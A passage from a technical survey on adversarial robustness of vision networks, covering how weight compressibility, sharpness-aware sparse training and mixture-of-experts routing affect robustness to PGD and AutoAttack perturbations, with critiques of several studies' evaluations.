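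The ranking also depends on how large a perturbation the attack is allowed. Piras and colleagues used another attack to find the smallest change to each image that made the network misclassify it, and plotted robust accuracy against perturbation size. Among the top three methods, HARP was usually the most robust to small perturbations, Flying Bird to those near 8/255 and HYDRA to larger ones.

### How compressible layers can amplify attacks

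*On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason why some kinds of sparsity could make networks easier to fool. It studies structured compressibility, in which a few neurons or directions account for most of the total magnitude of a layer's weights. Removing the rest changes the layer little, but an attacker can concentrate on the few that matter.

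The directions come from the layer's singular values. A matrix stretches or shrinks its input by a different factor along each of a set of perpendicular directions, and the singular values are those factors. The largest one is the layer's Lipschitz constant for L2 changes. For a weight matrix W with h singular values, Barsbey and colleagues prove that

largest singular value ≤ (1 − t)/(1 − β) × (√h/k) × ‖W‖_F.

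k is the number of dominant singular values, and t is the share of the sum of all singular values that comes from the rest. If the k-th largest singular value is 20% smaller than the largest, β is 0.2. ‖W‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. With the other quantities fixed, a layer with a smaller k or t is more compressible and has a higher limit.

Suppose h is 100 and ‖W‖_F is 10. If all 100 singular values equal 1, no input change can grow in length as it passes through the layer. If the same norm is concentrated in four equal singular values, each is 5, and an attack in one of the four corresponding directions becomes five times as long. The formula correctly gives the concentrated layer a higher limit but can exaggerate the difference. Its limit is 1 for the even layer, which is exact, and 25 for the concentrated one, which is five times too high.

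A similar formula for L-infinity attacks uses the sum of the absolute weights in each neuron's row instead of the singular values. To cover a whole network, Barsbey and colleagues multiply the layers' limits and correct for how well the strong directions of neighbouring layers line up. For a two-class network with the logistic loss, the result is

adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + δ × L̂ × ‖C‖,

where δ is the attack budget, L̂ is the limit on the Lipschitz constant of everything before the last layer, and C contains the last layer's weights.

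The argument assumes that the total size of the weights stays fixed. Deleting 96 of the 100 equal singular values would leave the largest at 1, so deletion alone would not make the layer more sensitive. The layer becomes more sensitive when training strengthens the few remaining directions, before pruning or during retraining afterward. Guo and colleagues' theorem considers deletion without such retraining, which is one reason the two theories reach opposite conclusions.

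### Testing the sensitive directions

Barsbey and colleagues first trained a small MNIST network with a penalty that concentrated its singular values, while keeping ‖W‖_F constant. As the penalty increased, the network lost less accuracy when they removed its smaller singular values, but its accuracy under attack fell sharply. The attacks also aligned more closely with the dominant directions and changed the hidden features more, relative to the features of the original image. These observations support the proposed mechanism as well as the overall effect.

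The same decline in robustness appeared in fully connected networks and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, whether the team encouraged a few dominant neurons or a few dominant directions. It also appeared in a vision transformer and in the image classifier CLIP after fine-tuning. In a network with two hidden layers, the theoretical limit correlated at 0.947 with the measured difference between adversarial and clean loss. Most of these experiments compared unpruned networks that differed in compressibility, which separates the effect of compressibility from the damage done by pruning.

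Barsbey and colleagues also tried adversarial training, using batches in which half the images were attacked. This raised robust accuracy overall, but more compressible networks still did worse, by about the same relative amount as without it. They used the usual budgets of 8/255 for L-infinity attacks and 0.5 for L2 attacks, and relied on Auto-PGD rather than the full AutoAttack for the main tests.

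Compressibility also made networks vulnerable to universal adversarial examples, where a single perturbation fools the network on many different images. Increasing the overall size of the weights lowered ordinary robustness but did not create this vulnerability. That fits the theory, because larger weights amplify every direction equally, whereas compressibility creates a few directions that are sensitive for many images. The vulnerability carried over to a new task. Among ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-100 and then adapted to CIFAR-10 by replacing only the last layer, those with more compressible features were again less robust.

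Compressible networks still have an advantage under heavy pruning. In adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks, the ordinary version was more robust before pruning, but its accuracy and robustness fell faster as filters were removed. The compressible version did not match the unpruned ordinary network at any level of pruning. Allowing sparsity to vary between layers and penalizing large differences among the strongest filters reduced the damage.

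These results don't directly contradict the benefits Chen and colleagues report. Flying Bird deletes individual weights, and the remaining ones can still be spread over many neurons and directions. Piras and colleagues' comparison of structured and unstructured pruning is consistent with this distinction. At 90% sparsity on CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 pruned with HARP had 41.6% robust accuracy with structured pruning and 45.4% with unstructured pruning. But structured pruning usually lowers clean accuracy too, so sensitive directions need not be the cause, and one method, TwinRep, was slightly more robust with structured pruning.

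### Training for flatness and sparsity together

Several methods seek both flat minima and sparse weights, partly because a network at a flat minimum should lose less accuracy when pruning changes its weights. Bair, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Pruning for Robust Sparse Networks*, perturb the weights during training to prepare the network for pruning and make it less sensitive to unfamiliar images. They report that pruned networks improved by up to 6% on ImageNet-C, a set of images with noise, blur and similar corruptions, and by up to 4% on ImageNet V2, a newly collected test set. Object detection on corrupted photographs also improved by up to 4%.

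*SAFE* (2025) minimizes sharpness under a sparsity constraint. It uses an augmented Lagrangian, which penalizes violations of the constraint and adjusts the penalty during training. It reports flatter networks and better generalization than competing pruning methods, along with robustness to noisy data during both training and use. It attributes that robustness to the sharpness minimization.

Ueno, Hayashi and Kato (2026), in *Sparsity-Adaptive Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, argue that earlier methods of this kind brought only limited gains in robustness to corruptions. They adjust SAM's radius as the network becomes sparser to keep the average absolute weight change roughly constant. With a fixed radius, each weight would move about 3.2 times as far in a network with a tenth as many weights. At 80–90% sparsity, they report better accuracy on corrupted CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet images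 than the pruning methods they compared it with, without a loss of clean accuracy.

The main robustness results for all three methods concern noise, common corruptions or new test images rather than adversarial attacks, so they cannot replace adversarial tests. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with dense networks, for example, SAM made CIFAR-10 classifiers considerably more robust to small attacks but slightly less accurate on corrupted images.

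## Mixture-of-experts routing, robustness and flatness

Unlike pruning, which deletes the same weights for every input, a mixture-of-experts layer keeps all its weights but uses different ones for different inputs. It can therefore have many more weights than a dense layer without needing much more computation per input. An attacker can either fool the expert that handles the input or get the router to send the input to a worse expert.

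### Soft and top-k routing

The router gives each expert i a score, usually the dot product of the input x with a trained vector sᵢ. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities pᵢ. In soft routing, every expert processes the input, and the layer outputs the weighted mean of their results:

f(x) = p₁(x)f₁(x) + p₂(x)f₂(x) + … + p_E(x)f_E(x).

In top-k routing, only the k experts with the highest probabilities process the input. This makes it sparse, unlike soft routing, so comparing the two over the same experts can help show whether sparsity matters.

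Routers tend to send most inputs to a few experts. An expert that receives more training examples improves faster, so the router sends it even more. This is called routing collapse. To prevent this, training usually includes a load-balancing loss that penalizes uneven use of the experts.

### More parameters without more computation

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, gave a theoretical reason to expect that robustness requires many parameters. They proved, under certain conditions, that a function with P parameters that memorizes N training examples of D numbers each has a Lipschitz constant of at least roughly

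√(ND/P).

Quadrupling the parameters halves this minimum Lipschitz constant. The formula does not depend on the amount of computation, so Puigcerver, Jenatton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Mixture of Experts*, asked whether experts could make a network more robust by adding parameters without much extra computation. Their largest routed network has 981 million parameters, compared with 102 million in its dense counterpart, so its minimum is about 3.1 times lower. But the actual Lipschitz constant of a large network can be far above the minimum.

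### How the router adds sensitivity

Puigcerver and colleagues analyse soft routing, whose output changes smoothly with the input. By the product rule, its gradient is

∇f = Σ pᵢ∇fᵢ + Σ fᵢ∇pᵢ, with ∇pᵢ = pᵢ(sᵢ − s̄),

where s̄ is the mean of the score vectors, weighted by the probabilities. The first sum is a weighted mean of the experts' gradients, so it can't be larger than the gradient of the most sensitive expert. The second sum is the router's contribution.

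Because the probabilities always add up to 1, their gradients add up to zero. One can therefore subtract the same number from every fᵢ without changing the second sum. Subtracting the layer's output f gives

router term = Σ pᵢ(fᵢ − f)(sᵢ − s̄).

This term is zero when all experts agree and grows in proportion to their disagreement. With two experts, it simplifies to (f₁ − f₂)∇p₁, where ∇p₁ = p₁(1 − p₁)(s₁ − s₂).

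Suppose the router weights two experts equally, and p₁ rises at a rate of 3 per unit of distance in the steepest direction. If the experts output 1 and −1, the router adds 2 × 3 = 6 to the layer's slope. If they output 0.55 and 0.45, it adds only 0.1 × 3 = 0.3.

The router's certainty matters too. If the slope of p₁ is 3 at p₁ = 0.5, the two score vectors differ by a vector of length 12. With the same vectors and p₁ = 0.99, the slope is about 0.12, and experts with outputs of 1 and −1 add only 0.24 to the slope of the combined output. The router is therefore mainly a weakness on inputs where it is undecided and the experts disagree.

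Top-k routing is discontinuous, so this analysis doesn't cover it directly. Multiplying the score vectors by ever larger numbers brings soft routing closer to top-1 routing. The slope at the boundary between two experts grows without bound, and in the limit the output jumps from one expert's answer to the other's. The jump is 2 in the first example and 0.1 in the second, so disagreement between neighbouring experts still determines the damage. Such jumps can also cause gradient masking.

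### When separate experts are smoother

The experts' own sensitivity depends on how the router divides the data. Puigcerver and colleagues study this using linear experts fitted by least squares, with examples assigned to experts in advance. The Lipschitz constant of a linear model is the length of its weight vector.

Suppose the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) both have target 1. A dense linear model needs the weights (1, 1), which have length 1.41. Two linear experts that each fit one example need only (1, 0) and (0, 1), which each have length 1. In general, if the data fall into E perpendicular groups and each has its own expert, the squared length of the dense weights is the sum of the experts' squared lengths. If the experts' weight vectors are equally long, each expert's Lipschitz constant is smaller than the dense model's by a factor of √E, or about 5.7 for 32 experts. This matches Bubeck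 and Sellke's formula, because E linear experts have E times as many parameters as one.

Their main theorem extends this result to groups that are only roughly perpendicular:

‖w‖² ≥ Σ (‖wᵢ‖ − ε₁a − ε₂bᵢ)².

Here w is the vector of dense weights and wᵢ is the vector of weights for expert i. ε₁ measures how poorly a set of perpendicular subspaces fits the groups, and ε₂ measures how much the groups overlap. The factors a and bᵢ depend on the inputs and targets, and any negative bracket is set to zero. The guaranteed advantage disappears as the overlap grows.

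Separate experts can also be more sensitive than a dense model. If the inputs 1 and −1 both have target 1, and a separate linear expert with no constant term fits each input, the experts have slopes of 1 and −1. A single linear model of the same form, fitted to both inputs, has a slope of 0, but its low sensitivity is of no use because it outputs 0 for both inputs and misses both targets.

A second theorem covers overlapping groups, but its condition nearly assumes the conclusion. When the data have no noise, the distance between the dense weight vector and each expert's weight vector must be at least twice the norm of the expert's vector. By the triangle inequality, the dense vector's norm is then at least as large as the expert's.

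Both theorems assume a fixed assignment of examples to experts, so neither includes the router term. They show how specialization could make the experts smoother, but not that a learned router would divide real images this way or resist manipulation.

### Attacks on ImageNet

Puigcerver and colleagues compared the dense vision transformer ViT-B/32 with V-MoE-B/32, which replaces every second feedforward layer with 32 experts and uses top-2 routing. They pretrained both networks on JFT-300M, a private collection of photographs, fine-tuned them on ImageNet and attacked them with 40 steps of L-infinity PGD.

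The routed network made fewer errors than ViT-B/32 over a wide range of attack budgets. It also did better when both networks had adversarial fine-tuning with a budget of 8/255. The comparison included ViT-B++/32, a larger dense network with roughly the same accuracy as the routed one:

| | ViT-B/32 | V-MoE-B/32 | ViT-B++/32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters, millions | 102 | 981 | 194 |
| Active parameters, millions | 102 | 131 | 194 |
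| Billions of operations per image | 8.9 | 12.4 | 17.9 |
| Error on clean ImageNet images | 19.3% | 17.8% | 17.2% |

Puigcerver and colleagues describe ViT-B/32 and V-MoE-B/32 as requiring the same amount of computation, but V-MoE-B/32, the routed network, uses 39% more operations. The larger dense network roughly matched the routed network's robustness with a fifth as many parameters and 44% more computation. Routing therefore seems to improve robustness with efficient use of computation but very inefficient use of parameters.

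Part of the routed network's advantage under attack may come from its better accuracy on clean images. Its error rate was already 1.5 points lower than the dense network's before any attack, and the two error rates followed the same trend as the budget grew.

Changing the number of experts is a cleaner test of the effect of parameter count, because it barely changes the amount of computation. On JFT-300M, robustness improved with the number of experts up to 16, but so did clean accuracy. After fine-tuning on ImageNet, all the networks with more than two experts were about equally robust, although their total size ranged from 187 million to 981 million parameters.

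The attacks often changed the routing. Puigcerver and colleagues measured this change as one minus the overlap between the sets of experts chosen for each token before and after an attack. In one layer, the measure reached almost 0.2 under PGD and about 0.5 under Auto-PGD. A value of 0.5 would arise if three quarters of the tokens had one of their two experts replaced. Because the network stayed more accurate than ViT-B/32, they infer that experts near a routing boundary give similar outputs, which would keep the router term small.

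Auto-PGD with 100 steps was slightly stronger than PGD but ranked the networks the same way. Also attacking the load-balancing loss, to overload some experts, gave no significant advantage. These checks make the result more credible, but neither attack is designed for the jumps between experts, and the tests did not include the full AutoAttack.

### Adversarial training with a router

Convolutional networks gave a less favourable result. In *Robust Mixture-of-Expert Training for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2023) divided each convolutional layer into experts made of subsets of its channels. Their usual settings gave each layer two experts, each with half the channels, and a router chose one of them. They compared the routed network with the full dense network and with a dense network of half the width, which uses about as many weights per image as the routed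 one.

With ordinary adversarial training, the routed networks were less robust than the half-width network in all 12 combinations of dataset and architecture, even though they had more parameters in total.

To find out why, Zhang, Cai and colleagues trained the routers and experts separately on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18. Adversarially training only the routers raised accuracy under 50-step PGD from 0% to 37.6%, compared with 47.7% for the half-width network. The attack changed no routing choices on 76.3% of test images, but it still changed the predicted label on more than half of those. Adversarially training the experts as well improved overall robustness but made the routers easier to manipulate. A router adapted to one set of experts may no longer suit them after their weights change.

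Their method, AdvMoE, alternates between the two parts. For each pair of training batches, it does the following:

1. Attack the first batch and update the routers, with the experts held fixed.
2. Attack the second batch and update the experts, with the routers held fixed.

This takes about twice as much computation as ordinary adversarial training. The table gives robust accuracy in percent at 8/255, first under 50-step PGD and then under AutoAttack. The pruned network uses about as much computation per image as the half-width one.

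| Network and training | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full dense | 50.1 / 44.7 | 51.8 / 45.1 | 27.2 / 23.1 | 27.9 / 23.5 |
| Half-width dense | 48.1 / 42.2 | 50.7 / 44.1 | 26.4 / 22.1 | 26.3 / 22.2 |
| Pruned | 47.9 / 42.1 | 49.0 / 44.0 | 26.1 / 21.9 | 25.8 / 22.0 |
| Routed, ordinary adversarial training | 45.6 / 40.4 | 46.7 / 41.1 | 22.7 / 16.3 | 22.9 / 17.9 |
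| Routed, AdvMoE | 51.8 / 45.1 | 55.7 / 45.9 | 28.1 / 23.3 | 28.8 / 23.6 |

Zhang, Cai and colleagues emphasize a robustness gain of 1 to 4 points over the full dense network. They measured that gain with PGD, and AdvMoE was less robust than the dense network in three of the 12 combinations. Under AutoAttack, which they ran on the four combinations in the table, the gain was only 0.1 to 0.8 points. The largest PGD gain, on CIFAR-10 with WideResNet, fell from 4.0 points to 0.8, so PGD probably failed to find many adversarial examples for the routed network.

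AdvMoE's advantage over ordinary adversarial training of the same routed network is more solid, at 4.7 to 7.0 points under AutoAttack. AdvMoE also matched the full dense networks with 67–72% less computation per image. These results are better evidence that robust networks can be made efficient than that routing adds robustness.

AdvMoE helped less when its experts were small. On CIFAR-10, it beat the dense ResNet-18 when it had fewer than eight experts, each with 50–90% of the channels, but fell well behind when it had eight or more, each with less than half the channels. In a single test with a small vision transformer on ImageNet, alternating the updates raised robust accuracy under PGD from 44.6% to 45.9%.

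### When attacking everything works worse

Some routed networks are hard to evaluate because the obvious attack performs badly. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Robustness and Accuracy in Mixture of Experts*, built a CIFAR-10 classifier from four ResNet-18 experts and a top-1 router and trained it on clean images only. They then computed three attacks: one on the whole network, one on the experts with the router's weights held fixed, and one on the router with the experts' outputs held fixed. They tested every attacked image on the complete network. The table gives accuracy in percent at 8/255.

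| Part attacked | PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Whole network | 52.5 | 14.3 |
| Experts only | 3.1 | 3.0 |
| Router only | 54.7 | 55.2 |

Zhang, Xu and colleagues conclude that experts are more vulnerable than routers. But the images that fooled the experts also fool the whole network, so its robust accuracy is at most 3.0%. The 52.5% accuracy under ordinary PGD therefore looks like a result of gradient masking. In Zhang, Cai and colleagues' experiments, PGD with the same budget and number of steps reduced an undefended routed ResNet-18 to 0% accuracy.

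Zhang, Xu and colleagues add a term to adversarial training that keeps the second-ranked expert's output similar on clean and attacked images, in case an attack switches the router to that expert. This raised accuracy under PGD attacks from 53.7% to 69.1% and lowered clean accuracy from 79.1% to 77.8%.

They also blend the outputs of two mixtures, one robust (weight 0.7) and one trained for clean accuracy. Training the two together gave 92.3% clean accuracy and 74.6% accuracy under PGD. AutoAttack lowered robust accuracy to 54.6% when it targeted the combined model and to 45.6% when it targeted only the mixture trained for clean accuracy. The combined model's robust accuracy is therefore at most 45.6%. That would still be unusually good alongside 92.3% clean accuracy, but the differences between attacks show that the model needs an adaptive test. A comparison with a similar blend of two dense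 networks is also needed to show that routing contributed to the result.

The theory behind the method also has an error. For a routed network, the paper gives a safe radius equal to the predicted class's lead divided by a limit on how fast one output can change, but an attack can lower the correct output while raising another. If two class outputs are 0.6 and 0.4 and each can change at a rate of 1, the formula gives a radius of 0.2, but the outputs can become equal after a distance of 0.1. The bound for the blended model correctly includes both changes.

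### Single experts that beat the whole model

Pavlitska, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Experts*, placed experts inside ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 and trained the networks on CIFAR-100. In some networks, each expert was a residual block, which contains several convolutional layers. In others, it was a single convolutional layer. They tested the networks against 20-step PGD and Auto-PGD attacks.

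Adding experts improved robustness mainly with adversarial training, and made little or no difference with ordinary training. In ResNet-18, the most consistent gains came from replacing one residual block near the output with experts, while replacing two could lower clean accuracy. Routing each input to two experts gave more robustness than routing it to one, and using more than two added little.

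With the widely used switch load-balancing loss, routing still collapsed onto a few experts. An alternative loss, which rewards high entropy in the experts' average use, kept more of them active and usually made the complete network more robust.

Pavlitska and colleagues then turned off the router and sent every image through the same expert. In networks trained with the switch loss, some individual experts were more robust than the complete network. With four or 16 experts, the best reached about 25% accuracy under PGD, up to 7.5 points above the ordinary ResNet-18. Pavlitska and colleagues suggest that routing collapse concentrated adversarial training on these experts. The router still helped on clean images, but it did not send attacked images to the most robust expert.

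A network with one fixed expert is a dense network with no routing, so routing at inference cannot explain its robustness. Differences in overfitting might explain part of it. In Chen and colleagues' pruning experiments, robust overfitting lowered a dense ResNet-18's robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 by about seven points. The two studies used different training settings, but stopping the dense baseline's training at a good point might have made it about as robust as the best experts.

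### Experts taken from a low-loss path

Experts might help more if they specialized in different attacks. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Robust CurveMoE*, aimed to defend one network against L1, L2 and L-infinity attacks, where the L1 size of a change is the sum of its absolute values. They first trained one network against L1 attacks and another against L-infinity attacks, with weights θ₁ and θ₂. They then joined them by a curve in weight space:

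φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ₁ + 2t(1 − t)ω + t²θ₂.

As t goes from 0 to 1, the weights move from the first network to the second. Training adjusts only the bend ω, so that networks all along the curve have a low loss under the three attacks. Networks near each end are most robust to the type of attack that the network at that end was trained against, while robustness to L2 attacks peaks in between.

Zhang and Wang chose four experts from the curve, one with the best clean accuracy and one for each attack. They considered only networks whose accuracy under each network's worst attack was within two points of the best on the curve. Only the three layers most sensitive to attacks have separate experts, and the other layers are shared. A final stage of adversarial training adjusts the experts and routers.

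The main measure is union accuracy, the share of images the network classifies correctly under all three attacks. With AutoAttack, a WideResNet on CIFAR-100 reached 18.2%, compared with 15.9% for the better of two single-network defences. A small vision transformer on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, reached 39.7%, compared with 37.5%. These comparisons cannot show how much of the gain comes from routing and how much from the additional parameters, since neither baseline has several experts.

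Zhang and Wang also designed an L-infinity attack that pushes the router towards the L1 expert while trying to fool that expert. The next table shows how accuracy changes when they allow more specialized experts, meaning that an expert's accuracy under its worst attack can fall further below its best accuracy.

| | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, joint attack | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, joint attack |
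|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 2 points | 19.7 | 14.6 | 42.0 | 38.2 |
| Within 5 points | 21.5 | 10.0 | 42.9 | 31.8 |
| Within 10 points | 22.3 | 9.7 | 47.5 | 15.7 |

More specialized experts seem to make the network more robust under AutoAttack, but the joint attack gives the opposite result, reducing accuracy on ImageNet-100 to 15.7%. The danger in the router term is that an attacker who can choose between experts can exploit strong disagreement between them.

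The joint attack also casts doubt on the main result. If its figures give the accuracy of the complete network, as the description suggests, union accuracy is at most 14.6% on CIFAR-100 and 38.2% on ImageNet-100. That is below the better baseline's 15.9% on CIFAR-100, and it cuts the lead on ImageNet-100 from 2.1 points to at most 0.7.

Wang et al. (2026), in *Exposing and Defending the Achilles' Heel of Video Mixture-of-Experts*, report a similar weakness in video networks. Their attack was considerably stronger when it targeted the router and experts together, and training against this joint attack improved robustness. Standard attacks, including AutoAttack, are therefore not enough to evaluate a routed network.

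### Sparsity, capacity or adversarial training

A mixture-of-experts layer usually adds parameters, lets experts specialize and leaves some experts unused on each input. To isolate the effect of this sparsity, an experimenter would keep the same experts and training method and change only how many experts process each input.

Pavlitska and colleagues come closest to testing whether sparsity caused the gains, because they compare different values of k, the number of active experts. Going from one active expert to two made the layer less sparse and the network more robust. The second expert also adds computation, which could explain the improvement, so the result doesn't show that sparsity is harmful. But it doesn't support the idea that sparsity caused the gains.

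The evidence that extra capacity improves robustness is mixed. Adding experts helped Puigcerver and colleagues' networks on JFT-300M, but on ImageNet, adding more than a few made little difference. Pavlitska and colleagues found that robustness improved up to about eight experts and then declined, possibly because each expert received too few training examples. Extra parameters seem to help only when there is enough data to train them.

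Adversarial training affects robustness much more than the choice between a dense and a routed network does. Zhang, Cai and colleagues' undefended routed network had no robust accuracy under PGD, while every adversarially trained ResNet-18 in their CIFAR-10 comparison had at least 40% under AutoAttack. Routing may still let a network reach a given level of robustness with less computation.

*Robustness of Mixtures of Experts to Feature Noise* (2026) controls for capacity by comparing dense and routed models with the same total number of parameters. It assumes that the data have a hidden modular structure and noise corrupts the features. In this setting, leaving irrelevant experts inactive blocks some of the noise, and the routed model has a lower error than the dense one. Sparsity may therefore help even without extra parameters, but filtering random noise is easier than resisting an attacker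 who can choose a perturbation that changes the routing.

### Whether routed networks are flatter

Flatness could also explain why some routed networks are robust, but there is little evidence on this. *Mixture-of-Experts Models in Vision* (Rokah, Veress and colleagues, 2026), a student project at Uppsala University, compared three ResNet-18 classifiers on CIFAR-10. They differ only in the head, the final part of the network, which is either one dense network, a soft mixture of eight small experts or a sparse mixture that uses two of the eight. All three have about 11.4 million parameters and reach 100% training accuracy and between 87.9% and 88.2% validation accuracy.

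The project measured the curvature of the loss on training and test images:

| Head | Largest eigenvalue, training | Hessian trace, training | Largest eigenvalue, test | Hessian trace, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 2.38 | 22.8 | 63.9 | 1,180 |
| Soft mixture | 1.10 | 19.9 | 92.2 | 1,455 |
| Sparse mixture | 0.72 | 15.2 | 68.7 | 1,148 |

On training images, both mixtures are flatter than the dense network, and the sparse one is the flattest. On test images, the soft mixture is the sharpest, and the dense network and the sparse mixture are about equally sharp. Rokah and colleagues emphasize the test results and conclude that the soft mixture has higher curvature. But researchers who link flat minima to generalization usually measure flatness on the training set, where sparse routing was associated with flatness in this experiment.

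Some of these differences could come from the networks' confidence or the scale of their weights, both of which affect the raw Hessian. The table gives only one value per network, so it is unclear how much the differences would vary if the networks were retrained.

When Rokah and colleagues moved the weights further along the steepest direction of the training loss, however, the loss eventually rose faster in both mixtures than in the dense network. They attribute this to changes in routing. In a top-k network, a small change to the router's weights can replace one expert with another and make the loss jump. The Hessian describes the loss only while the choice of experts stays the same, so it can be small even when a slight weight change would cause such a jump.

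The project did not include an adversarial attack, so it cannot show whether the flatter network is more robust. The studies that attacked routed networks did not measure sharpness. Robust CurveMoE's low-loss path shows only that the loss stays low along one chosen curve. The loss could still rise steeply in other directions, so the path does not replace a sharpness measurement.

### Language models

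Evidence on the robustness of large language models with mixture-of-experts layers comes mostly from benchmark comparisons. MoE-RBench (2024) tests these models for hallucination, adversarial robustness and performance on unfamiliar kinds of input. Pavlitska and colleagues summarize its results as showing that they can be more robust than dense models, depending on the hyperparameters and on how they are trained and run. Such comparisons don't isolate the effect of sparse routing or measure flatness.
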